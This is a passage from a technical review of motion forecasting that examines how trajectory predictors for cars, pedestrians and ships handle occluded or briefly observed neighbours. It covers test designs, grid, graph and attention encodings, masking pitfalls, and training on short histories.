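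Jost and colleagues conclude that many neighbours make forecasts worse and nearly cancel out the benefit of the helpful ones. The table supports this for QEANet, LAformer and BeTop, but hardly for MTR and EDA, whose error falls by only 0.005–0.006 m when the harmful neighbours are removed. The column for helpful neighbours also relies on information that no real system would have. The researchers identified these neighbours by comparing forecasts with the true future, so some may have helped only by chance in that scene.

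Training the same model again can change which neighbours help. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random starting values, and the five versions agreed on the helpful neighbours little more often than by chance. A single version was consistent when they ran it repeatedly. A list of important neighbours from one trained model is therefore a poor guide to which ones a test should hide.

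Human labels are a better but imperfect guide. When Jost and colleagues removed the agents that Roelofs and colleagues' labellers had marked as causal, the absolute change in minADE was 61.7% of the original error for MTR and 72.7% for EDA. Removing the other agents gave changes of 12.7% and 17.0%. The two groups differ much more in their overall effect on these models than one would expect from the values of individual neighbours.

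Jost and colleagues also added a filter that compresses the neighbours' data before the model combines it with the target's. For MTR, the filter lowered the reaction to removing irrelevant agents from 12.7% to 11.6%, and to removing causal agents from 61.7% to 58.1%. A predictor that reacts less to a missing causal neighbour may predict better without it, or may have relied on it less when it was present. Only the error on complete scenes can distinguish these explanations, and it fell slightly, from 0.673 m to 0.664 m over the full validation set.

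Removing every neighbour raises minADE by at most 28% for the Waymo models, but in Lange and colleagues' line-of-sight test the standard predictor's minADE rose by 131%, even though many neighbours remained. The models and horizons differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that missing neighbours probably caused the smaller part of the increase in the line-of-sight test. The targets' own shortened histories probably caused much of the rest.

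Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, show another way a test can mix different causes of error. They took about 45,000 Waymo scenes and set aside the 15% with the most agents marked irrelevant in the human labels. They trained predictors on the other scenes, then deleted the irrelevant agents from the scenes they had set aside and tested on those. The final error of the four main models was 21–27% higher than on ordinary scenes.

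But Navarro and colleagues also tested a simple model that receives only the target's own track. Deleting the neighbours doesn't change its input, yet its final error rose by 12%. So part of the increase for the other models must come from the crowded scenes being harder to predict. Subtracting 12% from their increases wouldn't reliably correct for this, because different scenes may be difficult for a better model. Testing the models on the same crowded scenes with and without the deletions would isolate the effect of the missing neighbours.

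### Tests with real detectors

Line-of-sight deletion removes hidden agents but leaves the positions of the others exact. A real detector also misplaces agents, and a real tracker may confuse their identities. Waymo acknowledges a related problem in widely used forecasting datasets, including its own. Their inputs are boxes and lines inferred by perception systems, so a predictor's measured quality depends on those systems. Waymo has added lidar data to its motion dataset to help researchers study this dependence. A tester could run an ordinary detector and tracker on such data and compare the resulting forecasts with those based on the offline labels.

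*EgoTraj-Bench* already pairs real detections with accurate labels, but for pedestrians. It uses recordings of a robot moving among people indoors while overhead cameras filmed the same scene. The researchers ran a standard detector and tracker on the robot's video and projected the resulting tracks onto the ground. The predictor receives these tracks as its history, while the overhead cameras supply the true past and future paths. The overhead cameras still film pedestrians who walk out of the robot's view, so predictions for them can still be scored.

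The benchmark contains 36,947 such pairs from 210 minutes of recording. On average, 37% of the positions in the robot's histories are invalid, either because too little of the person was visible or because the track implied an impossible walking speed. The benchmark keeps only samples with at least three valid positions out of eight, which excludes anyone who has just appeared.

On T2FPV, a simulated dataset that renders the ETH and UCY recordings from a pedestrian's point of view, imperfect histories roughly tripled the error of MoFlow, the strongest earlier predictor the paper tested. Its minADE₂₀ was 0.67 m with imperfect histories and about 0.20 m with clean ones. On the real robot recordings, MoFlow's error was only 0.21 m, but the results table has no clean-history score, so it doesn't show how much imperfect histories raised the error there.

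The simulated histories were also much less accurate than the real ones. *EgoTraj-Bench* gives an error of 0.66 m for histories from the robot and between 1.23 m and 5.66 m for the five simulated scenes. The researchers attribute part of the difference to more accurate labels and better processing. A simulation can degrade histories more than a real sensor does, so the threefold increase found in simulation can't be assumed to hold for a robot in a corridor.

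The benchmark can rank predictors under real conditions, but it can't measure how much those conditions add to their error. The researchers' own model, BiFlow, learns to reconstruct the clean history as well as to predict the future. With 20 paths, its average error on the robot recordings was 0.19 m, 0.02 m lower than MoFlow's. With a single path, the difference was much larger, with BiFlow at 0.70 m and MoFlow at 0.84 m. One of 20 paths is likely to be close even if a flawed history has skewed the predictions, so a test of missing data should also report the error for a single path.

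CoFE, a module that corrects only the missing positions, had mixed results. On the robot recordings, it reduced the error of TUTR, a transformer predictor, from 0.58 m to 0.52 m but increased MoFlow's from 0.21 m to 0.26 m. The researchers think the remaining positions are also wrong in ways the module doesn't correct. They haven't measured the effect of each type of fault, so the benchmark doesn't yet show how much error comes from missing neighbours.

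### Choices in designing a test

**Random or structured gaps.** Deleting positions at random is easy and needs no geometry. *Beyond Patterns* (2025), for example, describes a robustness test that replaces 20% or 40% of the test frames with zeroes. If each frame is removed independently with a probability of 40%, the chance that the last five are all missing is 1%, yet a lorry can easily hide a cyclist for that long. Random gaps also tend to have a real position on either side, from which a network can guess the missing one. If the network treats the zeroes as real positions, the test also measures its reaction to false data, not just to missing data.

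Traffic itself produces structured gaps, so they are longer and often affect the neighbours that matter, such as a car about to come out from behind a bus. They also make scenes differ in many ways at once. A simulator gives more control over these differences. Ilic, Pechinger and colleagues combined the traffic simulator SUMO with ray tracing to study occlusion by static obstacles and moving vehicles. A tester could use such a tool to run the same traffic with and without one parked van, although simulated drivers may not react to each other as real ones do.

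**Hiding neighbours or the target.** A predictor usually relies most on the target's own recent motion, so gaps in the target's track can obscure the effect of missing neighbours. A test should therefore be able to hide the neighbours without hiding the target, and vice versa. This requires some artificial scenes, such as one in which a bus hides the neighbours but the ego vehicle has a complete track of the target, even though the bus would have hidden the target too.

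The choice of target also matters because Roelofs and colleagues labelled the agents that influenced the ego vehicle, whose driver could see most of them, but not those that influenced other vehicles, such as a taxi across the junction. A line-of-sight test needs labels for the taxi too, because the most interesting cases are neighbours that the taxi driver can see and the ego vehicle can't. Without new labels, a tester can use a rough substitute, such as whether the neighbour's recorded path crosses or joins the taxi's path within the next few seconds.

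Some target agents drive out of the recording car's view soon after the moment of prediction. Excluding them makes scoring simple, but it removes many of the agents that are about to pass behind something. The alternative is to average each agent's error over the time steps that have labels. An agent with labels for only the first two seconds then gets a low error because the near future is easier to predict, so the results should group agents by the length of their known future.

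Offline labelling can also fill a gap in an agent's recorded future path with an estimate. The score for that stretch then partly measures agreement between the predictor and the labelling system. Overhead cameras avoid this problem while the agent stays within the filmed area.

**Open-loop and closed-loop testing.** All the results so far come from open-loop tests, which compare a forecast with a recording, so the forecast can't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, a planner uses the forecasts to drive a simulated car, and the simulated traffic responds. This matters for occlusion because the car's movement changes what it can see. If the car creeps forward at a junction, a hidden cyclist may come into view before the missing information causes any harm.

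A closed-loop test also shows which errors matter. A 2 m error in the forecast for a car driving away may change nothing, while a 0.5 m error at a crossing may cause a collision. But the outcome depends on the simulated traffic. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) argues for judging long traffic simulations on the agents that influence the ego vehicle, and extends the scoring of Waymo's simulation challenge to cover them. If the simulated taxi doesn't brake for the hidden cyclist, the test can't show that the predictor missed her. It is therefore better to start with an open-loop test, then run a closed-loop test on the predictors that do well.

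### A test plan that changes one factor at a time

The following plan uses Waymo data to separate the error caused by missing neighbours from other effects. Each example in the dataset lasts 9.1 seconds. A tester could use three seconds as history and four as future, which gives neighbours more time to appear partway through the history than the usual one second does.

1. **Choose the targets once.** Run the ray casting with every agent casting shadows. Select agents other than the ego vehicle that are visible now, have complete offline labels for all seven seconds, and were out of sight for at least one step of the history. At least one neighbour within 30 m should also have a gap. Use exactly these targets in every run, and report how many others the rules excluded.
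2. **Prepare six versions of each scene.** They differ only in which neighbour and target positions the predictor receives, as the table below shows. For the version with random gaps, delete as many neighbour positions as the ray casting did, but at random places.
3. **Train three predictors.** Two share an architecture, one trained on complete tracks and the other on tracks with line-of-sight gaps. The third has the same architecture without any input for neighbours. Train each of them five times with different random starting values, because one run may give an unusual result.
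4. **Run every predictor on every version.** Keep the map, the targets and the scoring the same throughout.

The minFDE values in this table are invented to show how to read the results:

| Neighbours' tracks | Target's track | Trained on complete tracks | Trained on tracks with gaps | No neighbour input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 m | 1.02 m | 1.25 m |
| Line-of-sight gaps | Complete | 1.10 m | 1.06 m | 1.25 m |
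| Complete | Line-of-sight gaps | 1.35 m | 1.18 m | 1.55 m |
| Line-of-sight gaps | Line-of-sight gaps | 1.50 m | 1.24 m | 1.55 m |
| Random gaps | Complete | 1.04 m | 1.04 m | 1.25 m |
| None | Complete | 1.30 m | 1.27 m | 1.25 m |

For the predictor trained on complete tracks, gaps in the neighbours' tracks raise the error by 0.10 m, and gaps in the target's own track raise it by 0.35 m. Together they raise it by 0.50 m, slightly more than the sum, perhaps because neighbours become more useful when the target's own motion is uncertain. A tester who ran only the tests in the first and fourth rows would find the 0.50 m increase and might attribute all of it to missing neighbours.

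Training on gaps reduces the error in the fourth row by 0.26 m. Most of this comes from handling the target's own gaps better, since the improvement is only 0.04 m when only the neighbours have gaps. The same training raises the error on complete scenes by 0.02 m. Random gaps increase the error by 0.04 m and line-of-sight gaps by 0.10 m, so testing with random gaps instead would understate the increase by more than half.

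The predictor without neighbour input provides a check on the program. Its error must stay the same when only the neighbours change, so any difference points to a fault, such as a different set of targets. It also helps interpret the last row, because in an empty scene the predictor trained on complete tracks has an error 0.05 m higher than the predictor without neighbour input. That 0.05 m arises because the scene is unlike those in training, and only the other 0.25 m reflects the information that neighbours provide.

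Averages alone would hide the cases that matter most, so for each comparison the tester should also report the absolute change per case and the share of cases that get worse by more than 1 m. Both should be reported for all targets and for those whose path crosses that of a partly hidden neighbour. Waymo cuts several overlapping examples from each 20-second segment, so the examples aren't independent, and the tester should calculate margins of error by resampling whole segments.

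The next step is to replace the simulated gaps with the output of a real detector and tracker on the same scenes, without changing the predictor. If the error is well above that in the fourth row, the excess comes from faults that line-of-sight deletion doesn't reproduce, such as position errors and confused identities. If the two errors are close, the simulated test, which is easier to run, is good enough for comparing designs on that sensor.

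## Encoding neighbours that are present for part of the time

Training on incomplete tracks helps only if the network can represent a neighbour that was present for, say, two time steps out of five. Donandt and Söffker do this by describing the target's surroundings separately at each time step. Other designs link agents in a graph that changes from step to step, or give the network each observation of an agent as a separate item.

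### One grid per time step

Donandt and Söffker forecast the path of one ship travelling up the Rhine. Their model builds a grid of neighbours for every observed step, whereas convolutional social pooling uses a single grid of their positions at the end of the observation window. Each step's grid is centred on the target's position at that step and aligned with its direction of travel. A barge that was alongside three minutes ago occupies a cell in the grid for that minute, even if it has since left.

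Each occupied cell holds two numbers, the rates at which the neighbour's distance from the target is changing across and along the river. Together the grids form an array called the social tensor, with the shape

$$(W,\;L,\;T_{obs},\;2)$$

where $W$ and $L$ are the numbers of cells across and along the river, and $T_{obs}$ is the number of observed steps. The model measures distance along the river in waterway kilometres, and position across it relative to the edge of the fairway (the navigable channel). A ship beyond a bend is therefore straight ahead in the grid, even if the direct line to it crosses land.

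For each time step, the model then does the following:

1. A learned layer turns the two numbers in each cell into a vector of length $d$ and adds a code for the cell's place in the grid.
2. A mask marks the empty cells.
3. A transformer encoder applies attention among the occupied cells, so the vector for one ship can reflect the presence of another.
4. A decoder takes the target's own movement at that step as the query and attends to the occupied cells.
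5. The result, which combines the target's movement with its surroundings, becomes the input for that step in the main transformer.

The attention in step 4 is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qW^q\,(KW^K)^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)VW^V$$

Here $q$ is the target's vector, $K$ and $V$ both contain the encoded vectors of the occupied cells, and $W^q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ are learned weight matrices. The main transformer divides the possible movements into classes and picks the most likely class at each future step, so it outputs a single path.

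The mask matters because an empty cell still has a vector, which includes the code for its place, and can therefore get a high score. Suppose that a grid has only three cells, with the same scores as in the earlier attention example:

| Cell | Score | Weight without mask | Weight with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker ahead | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Barge alongside | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Empty | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |

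Without the mask, two-thirds of the weight would go to open water.

### An example with three neighbours

In this invented example, the target travels upstream at 3 m/s, and the model receives five observations of its surroundings, taken one minute apart. Donandt and Söffker count ships up to 1.5 km ahead or 0.75 km behind as neighbours. If the cells are 250 m long, each grid has nine cells along the river and three across, or 27 in total, and the whole array has 3 × 9 × 5 × 2 = 270 numbers. A tanker stays 400 m ahead throughout. A barge and a container ship come downstream at 5 m/s, so they move 480 m per minute relative to the target.

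| Minute | Tanker | Barge | Container ship | Occupied cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 m ahead | 200 m behind | Out of range | 2 |
| 2 | 400 m ahead | 680 m behind | Out of range | 2 |
| 3 | 400 m ahead | Out of range | Out of range | 1 |
| 4 | 400 m ahead | Out of range | 1,420 m ahead | 2 |
| 5 | 400 m ahead | Out of range | 940 m ahead | 2 |

The model attends to the tanker and the barge in the first two minutes, to the tanker alone in the third, and to the tanker and the container ship in the last two. It therefore needs no invented positions for the barge after minute 2 or for the container ship before minute 4.

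A program that fills empty cells with zeros still needs a mask. The tanker stays at a constant distance from the target, so both of its rates are zero, and without the mask the program couldn't distinguish a tanker 400 m ahead from open water.

Calculating a rate requires two positions, so if the container ship's radio signal began only at minute 4, its first cell has no measured rate. The program could use the speed and course in the AIS report instead.

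### The test on the Rhine

Donandt and Söffker trained the model on about 400,000 sequences. Each sequence included at least one oncoming or overtaking ship during the prediction horizon. They compared three versions with a five-minute horizon and one position per minute:

| Version | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 21.70 m | 38.55 m |
| Waterway context | 20.25 m | 31.95 m |
| Waterway context and neighbours | 20.06 m | 31.69 m |

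Describing the target's movement relative to the waterway reduced the final error by 6.60 m. Adding the neighbours reduced it by another 0.26 m, which is less than 1%. Donandt and Söffker report how much the error varies between test cases, but not between repeated training runs of the same model, so such a small difference could be due to chance. For forecasts of less than three minutes, the version without context was the most accurate.

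They also show one case in which the neighbours clearly helped. The target had moved aside for an oncoming ship, and the full model correctly predicted that it would return to its earlier line. The version without neighbours predicted that it would continue as before. This case shows that the model can use a neighbour correctly, but not how often it does.

Donandt and Söffker didn't report separate results for partly observed neighbours, or test the effect of deleting part of a neighbour's track. Such neighbours were probably common in the data. At the speeds in the example, an oncoming ship crosses the whole 2.25 km range in 4.7 minutes, so most oncoming ships would be in the grid for only part of a five-minute window. Donandt and Söffker also left the comparison with the older grid method to future work. They state that the model can deal with partly observed ships. It does accept them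 as input, but they haven't measured how accurate its predictions are in those cases.

The choice of data may have made neighbours look less useful than they are. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, a ship that the target will meet in four minutes is still 1.9 km away, outside the grid, so the model has to predict the target's reaction without any data on that ship. Donandt and Söffker also excluded the areas around harbours and ferry routes, where ships often join or leave the traffic. The small gain is less surprising given Jost and colleagues' finding that the effects of helpful and harmful neighbours can nearly cancel out in road predictors.

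### What the grid loses without identities

A cell shows that a ship was there, but not which ship. If the cell 500–750 m ahead contains a ship at minutes 2 and 3, one ship may have stayed there, or one may have left and another moved in. The rates can help distinguish these cases, since a ship approaching at 8 m/s can't still be in the same cell a minute later. But the model processes each minute's grid separately and passes only the combined vectors to the main transformer, which would have to infer from them that two observations belong to the same ship.

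This makes it hard to use a neighbour's own history, for example whether it has been slowing down for three minutes. Donandt and Söffker consider this history irrelevant if the model has each neighbour's movement relative to the target. That is plausible for heavy ships, which change speed slowly, but less plausible for cars. A car that has just begun to brake hard may have the same relative speed as one driving steadily, but the two will be in very different places a second later.

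The grid also cannot represent two ships in the same cell separately, because each cell holds only one pair of rates. An empty cell may be open water or may contain a ship whose signal has failed, and the mask excludes it in both cases.

Leaving out identities helps when the tracker is unreliable. If the tracker swaps the identities of two neighbouring ships, both of their cells are still in the right place, and only the rates calculated across the swap are wrong.

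### Graphs that change at each step

A graph represents agents as nodes and joins two nodes with an edge if one agent may influence the other. Abdel Madjid and colleagues distinguish dynamic graphs, which the program rebuilds at each step from the agents present, from static graphs, which have a fixed number of places. In a static graph, dummy nodes fill the unused places, and a mask excludes them from the calculation.

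Ivanovic and Pavone (2018), in *The Trajectron*, designed an early predictor for pedestrians who appear and disappear. At each step, it adds up the states of all neighbours of the same type and passes the sum to an LSTM. The sum has the same length for one neighbour or twenty, so the network doesn't need a fixed number of places. To stop forecasts from flickering when someone is at the edge of the sensor's range, the program multiplies the LSTM's output by

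$$\min\Big(\sum_j M_j,\;1\Big)$$

where $M_j$ depends on how long ago neighbour $j$ appeared or disappeared. In Ivanovic and Pavone's example, $M_j$ starts at zero and rises by 0.2 per step, while a neighbour that leaves fades out within one step.

This smoothing could be dangerous if a person steps out from behind a van. At the 0.4-second steps of the pedestrian data, that person would take two seconds to reach full influence. The delay also depends on who else is present. If another pedestrian has been in view for a while, the sum in the formula is already at least one, so a newcomer has full influence immediately. Fast removal is also a problem, because someone who has only gone behind the van loses all influence after one step if no other neighbour of that type is present.

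*Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) extended this design to mixed traffic and gave the edges a direction. Each agent receives edges from all agents within the perception range set for its class, so a pedestrian can influence a distant driver without being influenced in return. The model still sums the states of neighbours of the same class, which preserves some information about their number. An average would lose this information, since two identical neighbours have the same average as one.

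But different groups of neighbours can also give the same sum. If the program measures positions from the target, two pedestrians 4 m ahead walking at 0.7 m/s give the same sum as one pedestrian 8 m ahead walking at 1.4 m/s. The grid would put the pedestrians at 4 m and the pedestrian at 8 m in different cells if the cells were small enough.

For ships, Jin, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *STGDPM*, build a graph at each step and give nearby ships more weight. The weight between ships $i$ and $j$ at time $t$ is

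$$e_t^{ij}=\begin{cases}1/\lVert p_t^i-p_t^j\rVert & \text{if } 0<\lVert p_t^i-p_t^j\rVert<\tau\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $p$ is a ship's position and $\tau$ is the greatest distance at which the model links two ships. A ship 500 m away gets ten times the weight of one 5 km away. In tests on AIS data from Tianjin Port and the nearby Caofeidian waters, a limit of 5 km worked best. Smaller limits excluded useful neighbours, while larger ones brought the error closer to that of a model with no limit.

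Adding the graph to the network reduced the average error from 11.3 m to 10.7 m and the final error from 18.6 m to 16.5 m, measured on the best of 20 predicted paths. This is better evidence for using neighbours than the Rhine test, but it isn't evidence about ships that come and go. Jin and colleagues write that the number of ships may vary from step to step, yet their arrays have the same number of places at every step. They also filled the gaps in the AIS data before training.

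### Attention over single observations

A network can also keep every observation of every agent separate by turning each observation into a token, a vector that represents one agent at one time step. In the Rhine example, the tanker would have five tokens, the barge two and the container ship two. The target's token for minute 5 can attend directly to the barge's token for minute 2, although the barge has since left.

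*AgentFormer* (Yuan, Weng and colleagues, 2021) places all these tokens in one sequence. A time code shows which step each token comes from, but ordinary attention does not identify which tokens belong to the same agent. *AgentFormer* therefore uses one set of learned weights for attention between tokens of the same agent and another for attention between tokens of different agents. Numbering the agents doesn't solve the problem well, because the numbers are arbitrary and the network may treat them as meaningful.

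On the pedestrian datasets ETH and UCY, this reduced minADE₂₀ from 0.27 m to 0.23 m and minFDE₂₀ from 0.47 m to 0.39 m. Numbering the agents gave 0.27 m and 0.46 m, almost no improvement over having no identities. Identities can therefore matter a great deal, but the result can't be applied directly to the Rhine grid model, which always keeps the target's track separate. Without identities, AgentFormer cannot easily separate an agent's own past from that of the other agents.

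AgentFormer's formula for recognising identities assumes that every agent is present at every step. AgentFormer numbers the tokens in order and treats two as the same agent if their numbers leave the same remainder when divided by the number of agents. With pedestrians A, B and C, tokens 0, 1 and 2 come from the first step and tokens 3, 4 and 5 from the second. If A disappears after the first step and the program drops A's second token, B becomes token 3 and the network treats it as A. The program must either keep a masked placeholder for A or store an identity with each token.

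*Scene Transformer* (Ngiam, Caine et al., 2021) uses a vector for each agent at each time step. Its network alternates between attention along each agent's track and attention among the agents at each step. If a cyclist rode next to the target and is now hidden behind a van, one layer can pass information from the cyclist to the target at the earlier step, and the next can carry it along the target's track to the present.

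Salzmann, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Can See*, let every token attend to every other token. They argue that a change in someone's walking direction often affects other people only later, so the network should be able to connect different people at different times in one layer. Full attention takes a lot of computation in large scenes. With 128 agents and 91 steps, it compares about 136 million pairs of tokens, while one layer that attends along each track and another that attends among the agents at each step compare about 2.6 million in total.

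In these designs, the mask excludes missing observations. *ObsBridge* also uses the mask as a network input, along with the observed positions, the estimated positions and the size of the difference between them. Attention among the agents can then account for how well the observations support each track. On the robot recordings from *EgoTraj-Bench*, its minADE₂₀ was 0.29 m, compared with 0.31 m for BiFlow. Both figures come from a newer version of the data, on which BiFlow's error is higher than the 0.19 m published earlier. The two models differ in several ways, so this gain doesn't measure the value of the mask input. The clearest evidence for such an input is still Long and colleagues' test of visibility flags.

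### Choosing an encoding

A changing graph suits a system that must follow many agents continuously on a modest computer. One scene in the Caofeidian data contains 131 ships, which form 8,515 possible pairs, but a distance limit removes most of these pairs if the ships are spread out. Ivanovic and Pavone's recurrent network also keeps its state between steps, so each new observation needs only a small update. It produced 200 sampled forecasts in 0.08 to 2.00 seconds on a laptop processor, depending on the dataset. The drawback is that a neighbour's influence after it leaves depends on what remains in that state.

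Separate tokens are better when the past behaviour of an absent neighbour matters, as with the cyclist behind the van, but they need more computing power and reliable identities. Ngiam and colleagues measured 52 milliseconds per forecast with 32 agents and 175 milliseconds with 128, on a graphics processor without special optimisation. The 128-agent forecast took longer than the 100 milliseconds between successive positions in Waymo's recordings.

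The grid suits a single target in a channel, where "ahead" and "behind" have a clear meaning. It is particularly suitable if the tracker often confuses identities. On an open square or a complicated junction, the cells would need to be small to place people in separate cells, and most would be empty.

These recommendations are based on how the encodings work, because none of these papers compares all three on the same partly observed neighbours. The test plan above could make that comparison if the tester also kept the map, decoder and training data the same. Scenes in which a neighbour leaves before the present would be especially useful, because the encodings differ most in those scenes.

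### When the network reads padding as a position

All three encodings usually need padding, because programs process many scenes together in arrays of equal size. The padding is normally zero, which a network can treat as a real value. A padded neighbour is then exactly where the target is if the coordinates are centred on the target, and can be close to a real agent if they are centred on the scene. With the inverse-distance weights in *STGDPM*, a padded ship at the origin, 100 m from a real ship, would get five times the weight of another real ship 500 m away.

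Padding also creates false movement if the program calculates speeds before it applies the mask. Suppose a car first appears 30 m from the origin, in data with ten positions per second. The step from the last padded zero to the first real position gives a false speed of 300 m/s. The speed at the first real step needs its own mask entry, because the position there is valid but the speed isn't.

A mask for whole neighbours doesn't prevent these errors, because it doesn't mark missing steps in a real vehicle's track. *GContextFormer* (2025) selects neighbours by their average distance from the target, then uses such a mask to separate real vehicles from dummy entries during attention. If a program included padded steps in the average as zeros, a car 50 m away that was visible for two of five steps would appear to be 20 m away.

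Ngiam and colleagues describe several precautions that are easy to overlook:

- **Normalisation.** Many networks rescale their values by the average over a group of examples. If 20 real cars have an average speed of 10 m/s and the array also contains 80 empty places, the average drops to 2 m/s. Ngiam and colleagues therefore exclude padding from normalisation as well as from attention.
- **Future information.** A recording's mask also covers the steps to be predicted. If the network receives that part, it can learn that a car is about to leave, which no real system could know.
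- **Missing and hidden steps.** The network has to predict future positions, so their cells are hidden from it but still need an output. A padded cell has no true position to compare with. Ngiam and colleagues use separate masks for the two purposes.
- **Empty tracks.** If an agent has no valid steps left, the program excludes the whole agent.

Every attention layer needs the mask, because padding that enters at one stage can affect real agents at the next. Chang and Kim found that applying their mask in only the encoder or only the decoder worked slightly worse than using no mask.

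When no neighbours are present, the mask excludes every cell, so all the scores are minus infinity and the softmax divides zero by zero. The resulting invalid number can spread through the whole forecast. One solution is to skip the neighbour attention at that step and pass on the target's vector unchanged. Another is to add a learned "no neighbours" vector that the mask never excludes.

Running the trained model on one scene, then again with 50 empty places added to the array, catches many of these mistakes. With any random sampling fixed, the two forecasts should match apart from rounding. This test can miss errors in normalisation, because many networks use fixed averages after training. Finding these errors requires checking whether the program left out the padding when it calculated the averages.

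## Predicting agents that have just come into view

A predictor can correctly mask every missing step in a new agent's track and still forecast its path badly. A car that came out of a side street one second ago has ten recorded positions, while the Argoverse 2 targets used to train the network had fifty. Ten positions contain less information than fifty, and the network was not trained to predict from so few. Training on shorter tracks can fix only the second problem, so it helps to know how much error each one causes.

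### Lost information and mismatch

The last second of a track shows a car's speed and direction, but not earlier behaviour, such as the car pulling out of a parking space three seconds ago or the driver slowing at every side street to look for an address.

A short track also gives a less precise speed. If each measured position is off by about 10 cm, a speed calculated from the first and last of ten positions, 0.9 seconds apart, is off by about 0.16 m/s. Over a six-second forecast, this adds up to a position error of almost 1 m. With fifty positions, it would be less than 0.2 m if the car kept a steady speed.

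The mismatch arises because training fits the network to histories of one length. Monti, Porrello and colleagues (2022), in *How many Observations are Enough?*, call this the "length-shift problem". They found that pedestrian predictors became much less accurate when given even one fewer position than in training. Xu and Fu (2024), in *Adapting to Length Shift*, call the same problem the "Observation Length Shift".

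Training another model on short histories makes it possible to separate the two causes. Write $E(a,b)$ for the error of a model trained on $a$ steps and tested on $b$. Then

$$\underbrace{E(50,10)-E(50,50)}_{\text{total increase}}=\underbrace{E(50,10)-E(10,10)}_{\text{mismatch}}+\underbrace{E(10,10)-E(50,50)}_{\text{lost information}}$$

*Recover to Predict* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports errors for DeMo, one of the most accurate predictors on Argoverse 2. With 50 observed steps, DeMo has a minADE₆ of 0.658 m and a minFDE₆ of 1.278 m. With only the last ten steps, these rise to 0.861 m and 1.533 m. A DeMo model trained on ten steps gets 0.675 m and 1.318 m. The mismatch between training and test lengths therefore accounts for 0.186 m of the 0.203 m increase in minADE₆ (92%) and 0.215 m of the 0.255 m increase in minFDE₆ (84%).

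Another predictor, QCNet, gives almost the same result. The share is smaller on the older Argoverse 1 dataset, where the shortest history is half a second and the full one is two seconds. The errors in this table are minFDE₆:

| Predictor | Short history | Full history | Short, trained on full | Short, trained on short | Share due to mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo | 1 s (Argoverse 2) | 1.278 m | 1.533 m | 1.318 m | 84% |
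| QCNet | 1 s (Argoverse 2) | 1.253 m | 1.526 m | 1.293 m | 85% |
| DeMo | 0.5 s (Argoverse 1) | 1.003 m | 1.267 m | 1.078 m | 72% |
| QCNet | 0.5 s (Argoverse 1) | 1.040 m | 1.172 m | 1.083 m | 67% |

The split is only an estimate. A model trained on ten steps may not extract all the information in them, in which case the true loss of information is smaller than the table implies. But these errors are for the best of six paths, and a planner that relies on the most likely path may lose more.

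The problem is also mostly limited to the first moments after an agent appears. The final error of the DeMo model trained on full histories is 0.255 m above its full-history value when the model has one second of history, but only 0.080 m above it with two seconds.

This test shortens the history of every agent in the scene, both target and neighbours. It therefore resembles the first second after an automated vehicle switches on its sensors more than ordinary driving, where one car has just appeared and the others have been in view for some time. It can't measure how much a neighbour's short track harms the forecast for a target with a complete track. The target's own track probably causes most of the mismatch, since the Argoverse 2 training data already includes neighbours with incomplete tracks.

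### Training on short histories

The simplest remedy is to train a separate model for each observation length. For Argoverse 2, Zhou and colleagues trained models for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 steps. The ten-step model would predict the path of a car seen for 14 steps (1.4 seconds), using only its ten most recent positions. This removes most of the mismatch, but it requires five training runs and keeping five models in memory. The forecast may also change abruptly each time an agent moves from one model to the next.

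Another difficulty is that tracks in a real scene differ in length. If the model needs all its input tracks to be the same length, a single newcomer with a one-second track means the program must cut every other track to one second. A practical compromise is to keep two models and use the short-history one only when the target itself is new. That model should train on scenes in which the neighbours keep their full tracks.

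Random truncation needs only one model. For each training example, the program picks a length and deletes everything older. Monti and colleagues tried this on the ETH and UCY pedestrian data, with a transformer that predicts a single path. The table gives ADE and FDE:

| Training method | 2 positions | 8 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each length | 0.56 / 1.12 m | 0.43 / 0.88 m |
| One model, random lengths | 0.64 / 1.33 m | 0.64 / 1.31 m |
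| Second network generates the missing past | 0.50 / 1.06 m | – |
| Distillation | 0.46 / 0.93 m | 0.43 / 0.91 m |

Random truncation raised the error at every length, to nearly the same level. Monti and colleagues think the model learned an average set of features that suited no length in particular.

In *TaPD*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with a more careful version. They trained one DeMo network on all five lengths but gave each length its own normalisation settings, because the average values inside the network change with input length. With ten steps, the final error was 1.289 m, compared with 1.318 m for the separate model. With fifty, it was 1.211 m, compared with 1.278 m, so training on short tracks also improved forecasts from long ones.

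The separate normalisation may explain why this worked, but the two experiments also used different data and trained on it differently. Fan and colleagues sum the loss over all five lengths, whereas random truncation may show the network only one version of a scene at a time. Monti and colleagues' result is therefore not a good reason to rule out training on mixed lengths.

Training should include histories of the shortest length expected in use. When Fan and colleagues trained their complete system without ten-step histories, its final error at that length rose from 1.203 m to 1.274 m.

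### Learning from a full-history teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the internal values of another, the teacher. In Monti and colleagues' version, the teacher receives eight positions of each pedestrian and the student only the last two. The student's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{GT}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{ED}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{DD}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{GT}$ is the error against the true future path. $\mathcal{L}_{ED}$ is the difference between the two encoders' outputs at the two time steps they share, $\mathcal{L}_{DD}$ is the difference between values inside the two decoders, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed weights.

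The teacher's values at the last two steps reflect the six earlier ones. To reproduce those values, the student has to infer what it can about the missing steps from the pedestrian's speed and direction and from the other pedestrians. It can't recover information that these inputs don't contain, and Monti and colleagues show it failing on sharp turns. But on average, its final error with two positions was 0.93 m, close to the teacher's 0.88 m with eight.

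A short history can even be an advantage if the tracker makes mistakes. Monti and colleagues replaced the hand-corrected tracks in a set of drone recordings with the output of a standard tracker, Deep SORT. The final error rose from 1.12 m to 1.46 m for the teacher, which uses eight positions, and from 1.19 m to 1.37 m for the student, which uses only the last two. Position errors build up along a track, so the six oldest positions made the predictions worse. The test used only people whom the tracker had followed for all eight steps without mistaking them for someone else.

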